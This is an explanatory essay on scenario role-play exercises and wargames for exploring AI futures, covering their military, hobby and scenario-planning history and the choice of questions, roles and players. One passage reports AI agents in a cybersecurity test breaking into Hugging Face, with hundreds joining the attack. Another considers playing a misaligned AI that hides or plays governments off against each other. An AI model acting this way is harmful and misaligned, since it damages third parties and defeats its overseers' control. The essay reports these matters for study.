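# Scenario-based role-play exercises for forecasting and testing AI futures

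## What a scenario role-play exercise is and where it came from

In a scenario role-play exercise, people play governments, companies, movements or AI systems in an imagined future and respond to one another's decisions. A facilitator or a set of rules determines what happens next. Armies have trained officers in roughly this way for two centuries, and researchers have used such exercises to think about advanced AI since about 2017.

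Suppose the game is set in 2029, and three people at a table are playing the United States government. The facilitator tells them in a note that an American company has a model far stronger than anything it has released, has had it for five weeks, and has told nobody in Washington. They have ten minutes to respond. They could send in the FBI, offer the company protection in return for access, or call the chief executive, whose player is sitting at the next table and is free to lie. The player acting as president wants to know how much China knows, and the people playing China have been given a separate note.

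The exercise in that room illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The scenario is the described future and the events that lead to it. Its author offers it for thinking or play and need not believe it is the most likely outcome. A role is the part a person or team plays, with its own goals, powers and information. The slip of paper is an inject, a new event or piece of information that the facilitator introduces during play. The ten minutes are part of a turn, a round of decisions that represents a longer period in the imagined world. If the players send in the FBI, somebody has to decide whether the raid works. This is called adjudication, and it can be based on judgement, argument, fixed rules or dice. The facilitator presents the situation, answers questions and often adjudicates. Hobby players call this person the game master, while military players use the term white cell.

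*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes AI games that usually run for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiate and then choose secret and public actions, and the facilitator responds with a "world update". The game ends with a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals whatever stayed hidden and the players compare what happened with what they expected. Players also record any outcome they think the facilitator got wrong. This is an important safeguard in a loosely run game, because the results depend heavily on one person's picture of how the world works.

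Role-play exercises are also often called tabletop exercises or wargames. A tabletop exercise is a role-play exercise run as a facilitated discussion, usually in a few hours. A wargame has opposing sides whose decisions change the situation, and it need not be military. Practitioners use both terms loosely, and one session can be both.

### The Prussian war game and its political descendants

In 1811 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian official in Breslau, devised a war game played on a sand table. Earlier war games had been elaborations of chess, but in this one neither side knew the other's moves (Vego 2012, *German War Gaming*). Players gave their orders to an umpire, who told them only what they would know at that point in a real campaign and used tables to work out casualties. In 1824 Reisswitz's son, a lieutenant, moved the game onto a large-scale map and had the umpires begin with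 a "general idea", a statement of where the main forces stood and what reason they had to move. Vego equates the general idea with the modern scenario.

In *Shall We Play a Game*, the historian Jon Peterson tells Chen that the younger Reisswitz was the first to combine dice with tables of combat results. Peterson also stresses that Reisswitz did not want the players to know the rules, because they were meant to write orders as a commander would, with the same uncertainty. The chief of the Prussian general staff declared, "It's not a game at all! It's training for war", and a royal decree required every regiment to play.

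Many officers disliked the war game because its rules were slow and its loss calculations tedious. Some players, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, used the rule book to win when they were supposed to be studying tactics. In 1876 Colonel Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the written rules and letting an experienced umpire decide the results. Historians call this the free war game, as opposed to the rigid one, and the usual account is that it eliminated dice and tables.

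Dice and free play probably coexisted for a long time, with umpires relying on dice for some things and on experience for others. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected the 18 surviving rulesets then known, published between 1824 and 1903, and found that nearly all kept dice. These include the 1874 and 1875 sets by Jakob Meckel, whom historians usually count among the founders of free play. Verdy's book is not in the collection, and the rulesets don't show what umpires actually did at the table. Most AI exercises today also combine dice with umpires' experience.

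It is harder to say whether the games made the Prussian army better. Foreign observers thought they had after it defeated France in 1871, but Peterson's answer to Chen is that nobody has ever had a way to test this. Vego's account of the years before 1914 shows what a game can catch and miss. When the younger Moltke, then chief of staff, gamed the plan to invade France through Belgium, the two armies on the outer flank ran out of ammunition two days before the campaign ended, so he created two motorised ammunition battalions. But the German games left out diplomacy and politics. Nobody played Belgian civilians or Britain, and the Germans were surprised when the civilians wrecked their own railways and Britain entered the war.

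Both schools of umpiring had difficulty with nuclear war, because no officer had experienced a nuclear exchange between two powers and there was no data on which to base tables of losses. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, responded with rival game designs, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs the two games from the archives.

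The mathematicians wanted a scientific instrument. Their players jointly ran nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, in full view of each other. A table set the damage from war in advance. For example, a hydrogen-bomb attack would destroy 50 per cent of a country's capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its military. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to be built into the model beforehand and not used during play, when the human would act as "something like an analogue computer".

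RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and built the opposite. Area specialists played the American, Soviet and West European governments and could attempt anything the referees did not rule unreasonable for that country. Players submitted their moves to the referees in secret, and the referees could leak them to the other side in full, in part or in garbled form. A "Committee on Nature" supplied events outside any government's control, such as famines, popular disturbances, inventions and the deaths of important people. Exercise designers now call such events injects. Herbert Goldhamer, who thought of the committee, argued that without it the game would reduce reality to what governments choose to do. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took up nearly all the working time of thirteen people, including three senior State Department officers,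 for a month.

In one session of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by using hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves.

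*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made the second group feel the seriousness of what they were doing. That may be right, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two games also differed in their players, length, secrecy, purpose and available actions, and there were only a handful of runs. It is safer to conclude that an outcome found under only one game design is weak evidence about the world, since two teams at the same institute gamed the same rivalry in the same years and got opposite answers about nuclear war.

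The social scientists' version was the one that spread. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official, took it up at MIT. In 26 games from 1958 to 1972 that the political scientist Reid Pauly later studied, players crossed the nuclear threshold twice. *Political Gaming*, an Army War College text from November 1959, acknowledged that some people raised their eyebrows at grown men playing games when they had serious business to attend to. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) defended the practice as a way to teach, to find research questions, and to test a strategy before it is used in the real world. The last claim is by far the most ambitious, and it is the one people still dispute.

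### From commanding armies to playing one person

The hobby branch began in the late 1960s with David Wesely, a Napoleonic wargamer in Minnesota. He invited his usual group to what they thought was an ordinary battle, but placed the two opposing commanders in a small Prussian town called Braunstein before the fighting started. According to Ars Ludi's *Braunstein*, he gave everyone else a townsperson to play: the mayor, the school chancellor, some revolutionary students.

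By Wesely's account in Olde House Rules' *The Braunstein Experiment* (2017), he had planned orderly turns and a scoring system, but the players began making deals with each other without asking or even telling him. Both the turns and the scoring broke down, and the session ran for about twelve hours. He had kept a column of French cavalry in reserve in case people complained that there was no battle, but he never needed it. The next two games failed, but the fourth, set in a banana republic, worked. Three quarters of its players commanded no troops. It usually ended with a coalition taking power and rarely with a civil war.

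There is a weak link to the military tradition. Wesely drew on *Strategos*, a set of US Army wargame rules from 1880, which contained little more than a loose suggestion that the referee might pass on what local civilians knew. Peterson sees a second link in the board game *Diplomacy*, which Wesely's circle played often and whose players win by choosing allies and then betraying them. He regards *Diplomacy* as an offshoot of the RAND games, but concedes that its inventor would vehemently disagree. He also told Chen that the earliest use of "role-playing game" he can find comes from political exercises that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held in 1964, in which one player was head of state and others held particular offices.

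Dave Arneson, one of Wesely's players, started a fantasy campaign called Blackmoor in 1971, according to DMDavid's *How Dungeons & Dragons Got Its Ability Scores*. He and Gary Gygax developed the idea into *Dungeons & Dragons*, which came out in 1974. Within a few years publishers were selling adventure modules for it, which are packages of places, characters, events and secrets that a group can play from without a fixed plot. The module solved the practical problem of how to prepare a world for players whose choices nobody can predict, a problem that designers of AI exercises also have. Gamers also reopened the Prussian argument about rules. Around 1980 the designer Ed Greenwood advised newcomers not to learn the rules, but just to imagine themselves in the situation and tell the referee what they wanted to do. Others replied that players who don't understand the system can't act meaningfully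 in it.

### Scenarios on paper

The third ancestor is the written scenario, which has no players. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, spent the 1950s writing out how a nuclear war might begin, continue and end, one decision after another. He called the results scenarios, a word from the film business. He wanted officials to consider sequences of events they preferred not to think about. After leaving to help found the Hudson Institute in 1961, he applied the method to technology, economics and society, most fully in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener.

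Companies picked it up, most famously Royal Dutch Shell. In 1972, Pierre Wack's planning group there showed managers a set of futures that included a sharp rise in the price of oil. The Arab embargo caused such a rise a year later. Scenario planning, the professional practice of writing several contrasting futures and testing decisions against each, grew out of this.

In a written scenario, one author or team decides how every party reacts. If they misjudge how the Chinese government would act, no one else is there to challenge them. In a role-play exercise, different people play the parties and pursue their goals. This sacrifices some care and consistency, because an author can work out a scenario far more carefully than a group can improvise one in an afternoon.

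### Why people began to play out AI

In 2017, Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined two other people in a role-play about AI futures, which "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin began running such games himself, at first with almost no structure. Players picked their own roles and tried whatever they liked. By early 2020 there had been more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Prussian wargames had moved from strict rules to looser ones, but this project moved towards fixed roles and rules, in the game now called Intelligence Rising. This was partly to make sessions more consistent and reduce the expertise facilitators needed.

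Avin and colleagues give reasons for choosing role-play that come from older work on policy games and forecasting. The method suits questions where the outcome depends on how several parties react to each other, nobody has a good list of what they might do, and large organisations may have to work together. It is better suited still when the parties are in conflict and people expect large changes, because small changes can be extrapolated from past cases. Advanced AI meets all these conditions because a few companies and governments hold most of the power and compete with each other, the technology moves faster than the institutions around it, and there is no earlier case to extrapolate from.

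These are reasons to try the method, but they don't establish whether its results are true. In one of the Cambridge games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income. China was preparing a small city on Mars, and newspaper sources put their confidence in the safety of a newly built general AI at anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. The facilitator decided how technology advanced and what the players' actions led to, and the unemployment figure did not come from a model of the labour market.

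A few ideas recur in nearly every AI scenario. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually all of it. Such AI is awkward to role-play. Clara Collier, Chen's fellow interviewer, had been in a game where some roles became smarter than any human. She asked Peterson how a designer should handle that, and he knew of no precedent. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Many scenarios center on AI speeding up AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next one sooner. Many also include the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to create it.

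Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, as reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. AI that can replace the best human researchers is still a forecast, but in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026), a group that writes scenarios and runs its own wargames, expects it in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate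 slowdown.

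## Choosing the question, the roles and the players

Planning an exercise starts with deciding what it is for. A company that wants to know whether its emergency plan works needs a different game from a ministry that wants its staff to think harder about AI, even if both start from the same scenario.

### What the exercise is for

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, divided policy games into four types in her dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020). *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes the types by whether the aim is to understand a problem or to address it, and by whether research on the problem is early or mature.

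System exploration games are suited to problems that are still poorly understood. As Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues explain in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), these games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may evolve. For example, a game could explore how automated AI research might change relations between companies and governments. The designer needs well-informed players who are free to try almost anything, and someone to write down their reasons, because the reasons are the main result.

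When a problem is better understood, the designer can compare conditions by running the same situation many times, changing one thing, and checking whether players decide differently. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human vs. Machine* with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan set in 2026. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon, the training of its crew and, in the second move, whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. Only China's stance had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but with 48 teams spread over eight combinations, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the other two.

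Lamparth and colleagues fixed the second move in advance to keep the teams comparable. The weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties whatever a team had recommended in the first move. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) say that scripting a game like this gives players less reason to care about the story, because their decisions can't change it, and that bored players may choose at random. Reddie and colleagues call the general problem a trilemma, because a game that is easy to analyse tends to lose realism or the players' interest.

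People run innovation games to find options that break with current policy. One good idea can justify the whole session, so representative players and a typical scenario matter less. But government teams in Intelligence Rising, the Cambridge game, often struggled to think of effective regulation, so a game meant to produce regulatory ideas should include people who know the subject and give them time. The fourth type, evaluation, tests players' actions against a standard that the organisers must write down before play, for instance that the company's board must hear of a model theft within two hours.

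Sponsors should also tell the designer how definite an answer they need. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions usually produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses.

All four types exist to collect information, but many exercises aim to change their players. Training is the older purpose, and Bartels says its benefits in military education are well documented. Organisers of a training game choose the players before the scenario, and can accept an unlikely scenario if it makes those players practise the right decisions. They should also leave time for players to make mistakes and try again.

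The other purpose is persuasion. Intelligence Rising's designers set AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that it might come sooner than they had expected. They also chose a short timeline to keep the geopolitics familiar. Avin and colleagues disclose the speed-up in every debrief. By 2024 the designers thought the faster timeline had turned out surprisingly accurate.

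Using one game for both persuasion and analysis is risky. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They later reviewed 43 games and found that companies outpaced governments in most of them. Companies may well do so in reality, but the games add little evidence for this because the designers built that outcome in.

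A convincing game may still fail to persuade the people who can act on it. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty recalls that several pandemic exercises held before COVID-19 anticipated the events and the policy obstacles eerily well, but did not prompt preparations or guide the response. Dougherty thinks wargamers should tell better stories. Having the people who control the budget attend would probably help at least as much.

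### Whether role-play suits the question

The five conditions that led the Cambridge team to choose role-play come from Edward Parson and J. Scott Armstrong, as summarised by Avin and colleagues. In 1996, Parson contributed interacting decisions, unclear options and many organisations. He had in mind problems whose stakes justified the expense and that were too complex for standard decision procedures. Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, added large change and conflict in 2001. The table applies all five conditions to four questions about AI.

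| Question | Interacting decisions | Unclear options | Many organisations | Large change | Conflict | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will a model pass a given benchmark? | Hardly | No | No | Usually not | No | Trend extrapolation, forecasters |
| Would voters support a pause in AI development? | Hardly | No | No | Perhaps | Some | Survey experiment |
| Could a company and its regulator shut down a dangerous model tonight? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Little | Tabletop exercise and a technical test |
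| How would two governments react if one had a covert lead? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Role-play with opposing teams |

Negotiation between players cannot establish when a model will pass a benchmark, even though companies' decisions affect the date. If the players need a date, the facilitator has to supply it, and they learn only what the facilitator already believed. Bartels similarly argues in War on the Rocks that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Extrapolation and forecasters' predictions are better for such questions, though far from reliable. In a 2022 tournament that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite, experts' and professional forecasters' predictions of AI capabilities for 2024 and 2025 were all too low, but the error could at least be measured.

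For the question about voters, researchers can show randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a pause and compare their answers. A dozen people pretending to be the electorate would be a poor substitute. But people tend to answer surveys according to their ideals rather than what they would do, as Reddie and colleagues note. Surveys also struggle to capture how one party responds to another.

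A tabletop exercise on the shutdown question can show that the regulator has no night-time number for the company, or that three people each think someone else has the authority. Engineers have to test the shutdown command itself on the real system, because players in the exercise will just assume that it works, or the facilitator will decide whether it does.

The covert lead resembles the company's hidden model in the imagined 2029 game. Washington's best move depends on what Beijing knows and might do, and neither government has a ready list of options. Several agencies and at least one company have to act together. The lead could shift the balance of power, and each government wants the lead for itself.

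"How might each government respond, and why?" is a better question for this game than "Will there be a war?" The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford that is building an archive of wargames, says that games can show how and why a crisis led to a particular outcome but do not predict what will happen.

### Which roles to include

A role can be a whole organisation or a particular office within it. Using whole organisations takes fewer players and makes the game faster, but each organisation then behaves as though everybody in it agreed. Avin and colleagues wrote eight offices for one version of their game: the president and defence chief of both the United States and China, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Alphabet and Tencent. This allowed alliances between offices as well as between organisations, such as one between the heads of the two labs, which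 could not have formed with one player per company.

Playing the holder of a specific office also takes more knowledge. Many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but they knew much less about running a technology company or an AI lab, so the designers wrote sheets describing each organisation and character. Whether separate roles are worth the extra work depends on the question. To learn whether a lab head would report a worrying test result to the chief executive, someone has to play each of them, but one team per country may be enough to study how two countries bargain.

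Choosing which parties to include is harder. In its early free-form games, the Cambridge project tried roles for militaries, health officials, robotics firms, advocacy groups, the United Nations and many others. It settled on four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that parties that could neither develop advanced AI nor govern it directly had very few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much.

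There is some reason to doubt this observation, because the facilitator decided every outcome in the free-form games, so an advocacy group could change history only if the facilitator thought such groups could. Avin and colleagues list the focus on powerful actors as a shortcoming and say that role-play can also take up marginalised standpoints. Leaving out affected people is partly a moral problem, since players can then treat mass unemployment as just a number. It is also a practical problem, as German planners found in 1914 after leaving Belgian civilians out of their war games.

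A fixed cast can also leave out organizations that are becoming important. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their game focused on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft while startups were producing the most innovative systems. They had chosen Microsoft mainly because it invested in OpenAI in 2019, but no team played OpenAI.

An easy partial remedy is to add one player who represents a different outside party each turn, perhaps a trade union, then a country with no large AI company, then a group of laid-off workers. Each party needs concrete actions it can take, such as striking, suing, leaking a document or blocking a data centre, because someone who plays "the public" with no powers will mostly be bored.

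The designer also has to decide whether anyone plays the AI. Nobody does in Intelligence Rising. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, and the facilitator narrates what follows. This works well enough for studying how governments and companies behave under uncertainty. Someone has to play the AI if the exercise is meant to study how a misaligned system might bargain, hide or play one government off against another, because a dice roll can't make those choices. The organisers then have to decide what goals the AI has and who else knows them.

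### Who should play

People given a role start to see the evidence from that side. Avin and colleagues cite two experiments that show this. Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck (1961) gave people the same data and found that their forecasts differed significantly depending on the role they were playing. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had people bargain as the two sides of a lawsuit. Both sides read the same case papers, but each tended to interpret them in its own favour. The disagreement was smaller among people who read the papers before learning which side they were on. Organisers of an AI game can do the same by giving everyone the common briefing before assigning roles.

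It isn't clear that organisers should try to remove the bias altogether. Real ministers and chief executives also interpret facts in light of their own positions, so a player who does the same may represent them better. The danger is treating what players say in character as their honest estimates. If the person playing Alphabet's chief executive says that the new model is 90 per cent likely to be safe, nobody should record that as a forecast. Organisers who want probabilities should collect them before handing out the roles or after the debrief.

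Players also portray some parties much better than others. Most Intelligence Rising players came from Europe and the United States, and many were visibly more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that confident players may still be inaccurate. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president when an election during the game changed the party in the White House.

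This affects what people can learn about China from a game. The same facilitators report that players acting as the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. Few of the players had special knowledge of how Beijing makes decisions, so this may mainly show how Europeans and Americans interested in AI safety imagine a sensible Chinese government. RAND's social scientists had area specialists for such roles. Adding even one person who has worked on Chinese technology policy would improve most AI games more than another briefing paper would.

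Some designers invent countries instead, because players tend to caricature real ones. But players may still treat the invented countries as real ones. Reddie and colleagues, who worked on SIGNAL, a nuclear escalation game with an unlabelled map, found people playing the large country at the top as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. This would probably happen faster in a game about AI, since any player told about two rival powers and a small island that makes most of the advanced chips will recognise the United States, China and Taiwan.

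Recruitment can limit the range of outcomes in a game. Organizers recruited players largely by word of mouth for the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, eight online and one in Singapore. All five conference games were at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often already worried about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The facilitators noticed that at least one party became a champion of AI safety in almost every game, and they acknowledge that the players' own views might be the reason. We can't tell from these games how often this would happen with other players, such as army officers or venture capitalists.

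Scholars disagree about whether players need to be experts. Some hold that only policy elites can show how policy elites decide, while others think elites differ little from everyone else. Reddie and colleagues decline to take a side. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, offers indirect evidence from a computer management game rather than a role-play. Players spent five simulated years deciding how much of a company's resources to put into preventing, detecting and recovering from cyberattacks. Across 1,479 runs, experienced professionals understood no better than inexperienced graduate students that defences take time to build, and both groups made similar mistakes about the unpredictability of attacks. But the professionals learned more from repeated runs about the need to invest early.

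Senior people may not handle delay well on a first attempt, and delay is central to many AI scenarios, in which models improve in months and laws take years. Senior players are more useful for their knowledge of what an institution can do, who has to sign, and how long that takes. Players' backgrounds also matter. In Intelligence Rising, technical players often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. A team drawn from only one of these groups will miss moves that the other would find obvious. Expertise also doesn't replace interaction between players, since people who acted out a conflict have forecast its outcome better than experts and novices who only thought about it.

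The right mix of players depends on the purpose of the exercise. Exploring a system requires experts, because the organisers want to collect their models of the problem. Comparing conditions requires many teams, which usually means accepting some less senior people, and even a large sample of experts can be unbalanced. Lamparth and colleagues say that their sample leaned towards the US perspective and reproduced the under-representation of some groups in the national security field. For training or evaluation, the best players are the people who hold the jobs in real life. Social Simulations' *Policy simulations* describes a format in which participants must play their real-life roles and work with real data.

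Even top officials can be recruited as players. The players in the two Sigma games of 1964 included the national security adviser, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Hoover Institution. But people that senior are hard to book, and some may avoid a move that would embarrass their office if it became public. A recently retired official often knows nearly as much and has less to lose.

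### A checklist before sending invitations

- Write the question in one sentence, and name the person who will use the answer.
- Pick one main purpose. If the game is also meant to persuade, list the rules chosen for that reason and don't count what follows from them as a finding.
- Go through the five conditions. If the answer mostly depends on a number, find it by another method and put it in the briefing.
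- For every role, name two things it could do that would change another party's plans.
- Ask who could upset the outcome but has no seat, and decide who will speak for them.
- Find at least one player who knows each important institution from the inside, and one who doesn't share the organisers' view of AI.

Some signs of a bad match appear early. Future of Security's *Wargaming for Security Analysis* warns of games built to prove a preferred plan, and of players who don't match the authority or constraints of their role. To check for the first problem, organisers can ask the sponsor to write down the expected result and what would count against it. If nothing would, a presentation would take less work than a game. During a trial run, the organisers should watch for players who keep asking the facilitator for facts instead of talking to each other, a team with nothing to do until someone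 attacks it, and a Chinese government team that simply waits to agree to a reasonable deal. All three problems are easier to fix before dozens of participants have set aside time for the full exercise.

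## Building the scenarios: the methods of professional scenario planning

Once the organisers of an exercise have a question and players, someone has to write the future scenario in which play begins. Most professional scenario planners follow roughly the same procedure.

### The standard procedure, step by step

Suppose a European health ministry has to decide by March 2027 which AI will handle records, appointments and letters in its hospitals. It can run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, on its own computers, or it can sign a seven-year contract with an American company that keeps its model private.

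The planners first write down this decision and how far ahead they need to look, in this case to 2034, when the contract would end. They then list the driving forces, which are developments outside the ministry's control that could make either option a good or bad choice. They might list thirty in a day of work with doctors, lawyers and engineers, from the price of computer chips to the next American election.

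Some things about 2034 are nearly certain. Pierre Wack of Shell used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can warn people in Benares, days ahead, that the river will rise. The ministry's planners include two such elements in every scenario. They can count the people who will be over 80 in 2034, because all of them are already over 70, and they know that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

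The planners rank the remaining forces by how uncertain they are and how much they would change the decision. They take the top two and check that they can vary independently. The ministry's planners choose the speed of AI progress and whether developers keep publishing strong models. Crossing slow or fast progress with open or closed models gives four futures. The price of AI and the number of companies selling it would be a bad pair, because more sellers usually mean lower prices, so two of the four combinations would be hard to believe.

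Each future gets a name and a narrative of a page or more, in which every event needs a cause. In the fast and closed future, which the planners call Gatekeepers, thieves use a downloaded model to empty thousands of bank accounts in 2028, and Washington bans the publication of anything stronger. By 2030 the best private models can run most of a hospital's administration, while the ministry's own model is three years old. If the ministry has signed the contract instead, the supplier knows the ministry can't switch to another company and charges extra for every new feature.

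The planners also need early signs that one of the futures is arriving. A good sign fits one future better than the others and appears while the ministry can still change course. Finally, they test each option against all four futures.

| Future | Early sign | Running a downloaded model | Seven-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, open models | Open models match private ones on hospital tasks | Cheap and good enough | The ministry overpays for years |
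| Slow progress, closed models | Developers stop publishing, and new models are barely better | Works, but the ministry has to maintain an ageing model | Works, with growing charges for extras |
| Fast progress, open models | Much stronger open models appear every few months | Works if hospitals can switch models each year | The ministry can't switch to better suppliers |
| Fast progress, closed models | A bill to license the publication of weights | Falls far behind | Excellent service, little bargaining power |

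Neither option does well in every scenario. The ministry could instead sign a two-year contract, keep patient records in a format that any model can read, and maintain a downloaded model as a backup. This would cost more than the best choice in any one scenario, so the minister has to decide whether the protection is worth the extra money.

### What happened at Shell

Wack made a grid like this around 1970, while working for Shell's French company. Its two axes were the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market. The result disappointed him. Giving all four futures the detail of an ordinary plan would have nearly quadrupled the work, and the exercise led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with each other. Wack later called such scenarios "first-generation". They helped planners ask better questions but didn't help managers make decisions.

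Shell's central planners had the same trouble in 1971, when they showed top managers four consistent, quantified futures that the managers could not use. Wack's group then worked out what each party in the oil market would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. No large exporter had both ample reserves and a use for all the money from selling them. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. This was close to role-play, except that one team played every country.

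In September 1972 the group presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply ran short in 1975, when exporters were due to renegotiate their price agreement. The group wrote the B family to show managers what they would have to believe if they expected no shortage. One B scenario needed three miracles. The first was large discoveries in every oil region at once, though Shell's exploration staff gave each region only a 30 per cent chance. If there were three independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would be less than 3 per cent. The second was that exporters would willingly deplete their reserves for money they couldn't use. The third was that there would be no war or accident, because the industry would have no spare capacity.

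Senior managers were impressed, but Wack admits that in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 Shell made the disruption part of every main scenario and added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too early. A government preparing for superintelligence to arrive in 2028 could likewise work out what its preparations would cost if superintelligence arrived in 2043.

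The embargo began that October. Michael Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) gives a less flattering account than the usual story that Shell had seen it coming. Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and went back to the scenario books. The highest oil price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called Energy Crisis. Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12 and says events proved him right. By his account, "the Rapids", Wack's name for the 1973 scenarios, first appeared in a book issued in October 1974, a year after the embargo began. Jefferson was an insider with his own forecast to defend, but the prices and dates come from documents that others can check.

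Historians also disagree about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Turnbull reports in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) that Bretton Fosbrook, who wrote a dissertation on corporate scenarios, doubts they affected Shell's strategy much. Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios had some influence, but adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. The historian Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that the scenarios also served to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role.

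Jefferson describes one expensive decision that Shell's planners influenced. They had expected higher oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. Shell left the venture in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Shell's planners seem to have understood why oil prices would rise but underestimated the size of the rise and expected it about two years too late. That was still much better than Shell's planning document of January 1971, which treated a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable. But we can't tell from one company in one crisis whether the method generally improves decisions.

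Few experiments have tested this. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that people who had worked with scenarios gave wider ranges when they estimated uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. He attributed the change to one bias offsetting another, since a detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely, which weakens people's excessive confidence in their first guess. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether they hear the same facts as gains or as losses. These experiments measured judgement soon after the exercise, so they can't show that an organisation will make better decisions years later. Shell's experience suggests that getting managers to act is the harder part. According to strategy+business,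 most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base decisions on them.

### Combining many variables

Planners who find two axes too crude can use morphological analysis. They list more variables, give each a few possible values, and discard contradictory combinations. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios this way between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors, kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. One was whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

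Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team reduced the number by ruling out pairs and triples of answers. It judged, for instance, that the United States and China would not enter a government-backed AI race unless AI could already speed up AI research. Ruling out that pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other seven questions can be answered in 2⁷ ways. The team grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines, and after feedback from 20 outside experts it published five scenarios with alternative endings.

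The team published its rules, so readers can argue with them. Under one rule, without a treaty, no developer can be a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Read literally, this also excludes a future in which a Chinese company leads everybody by a year. The thresholds also hide a lot of variation. For example, the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic would probably still count as a "no" on faster AI research.

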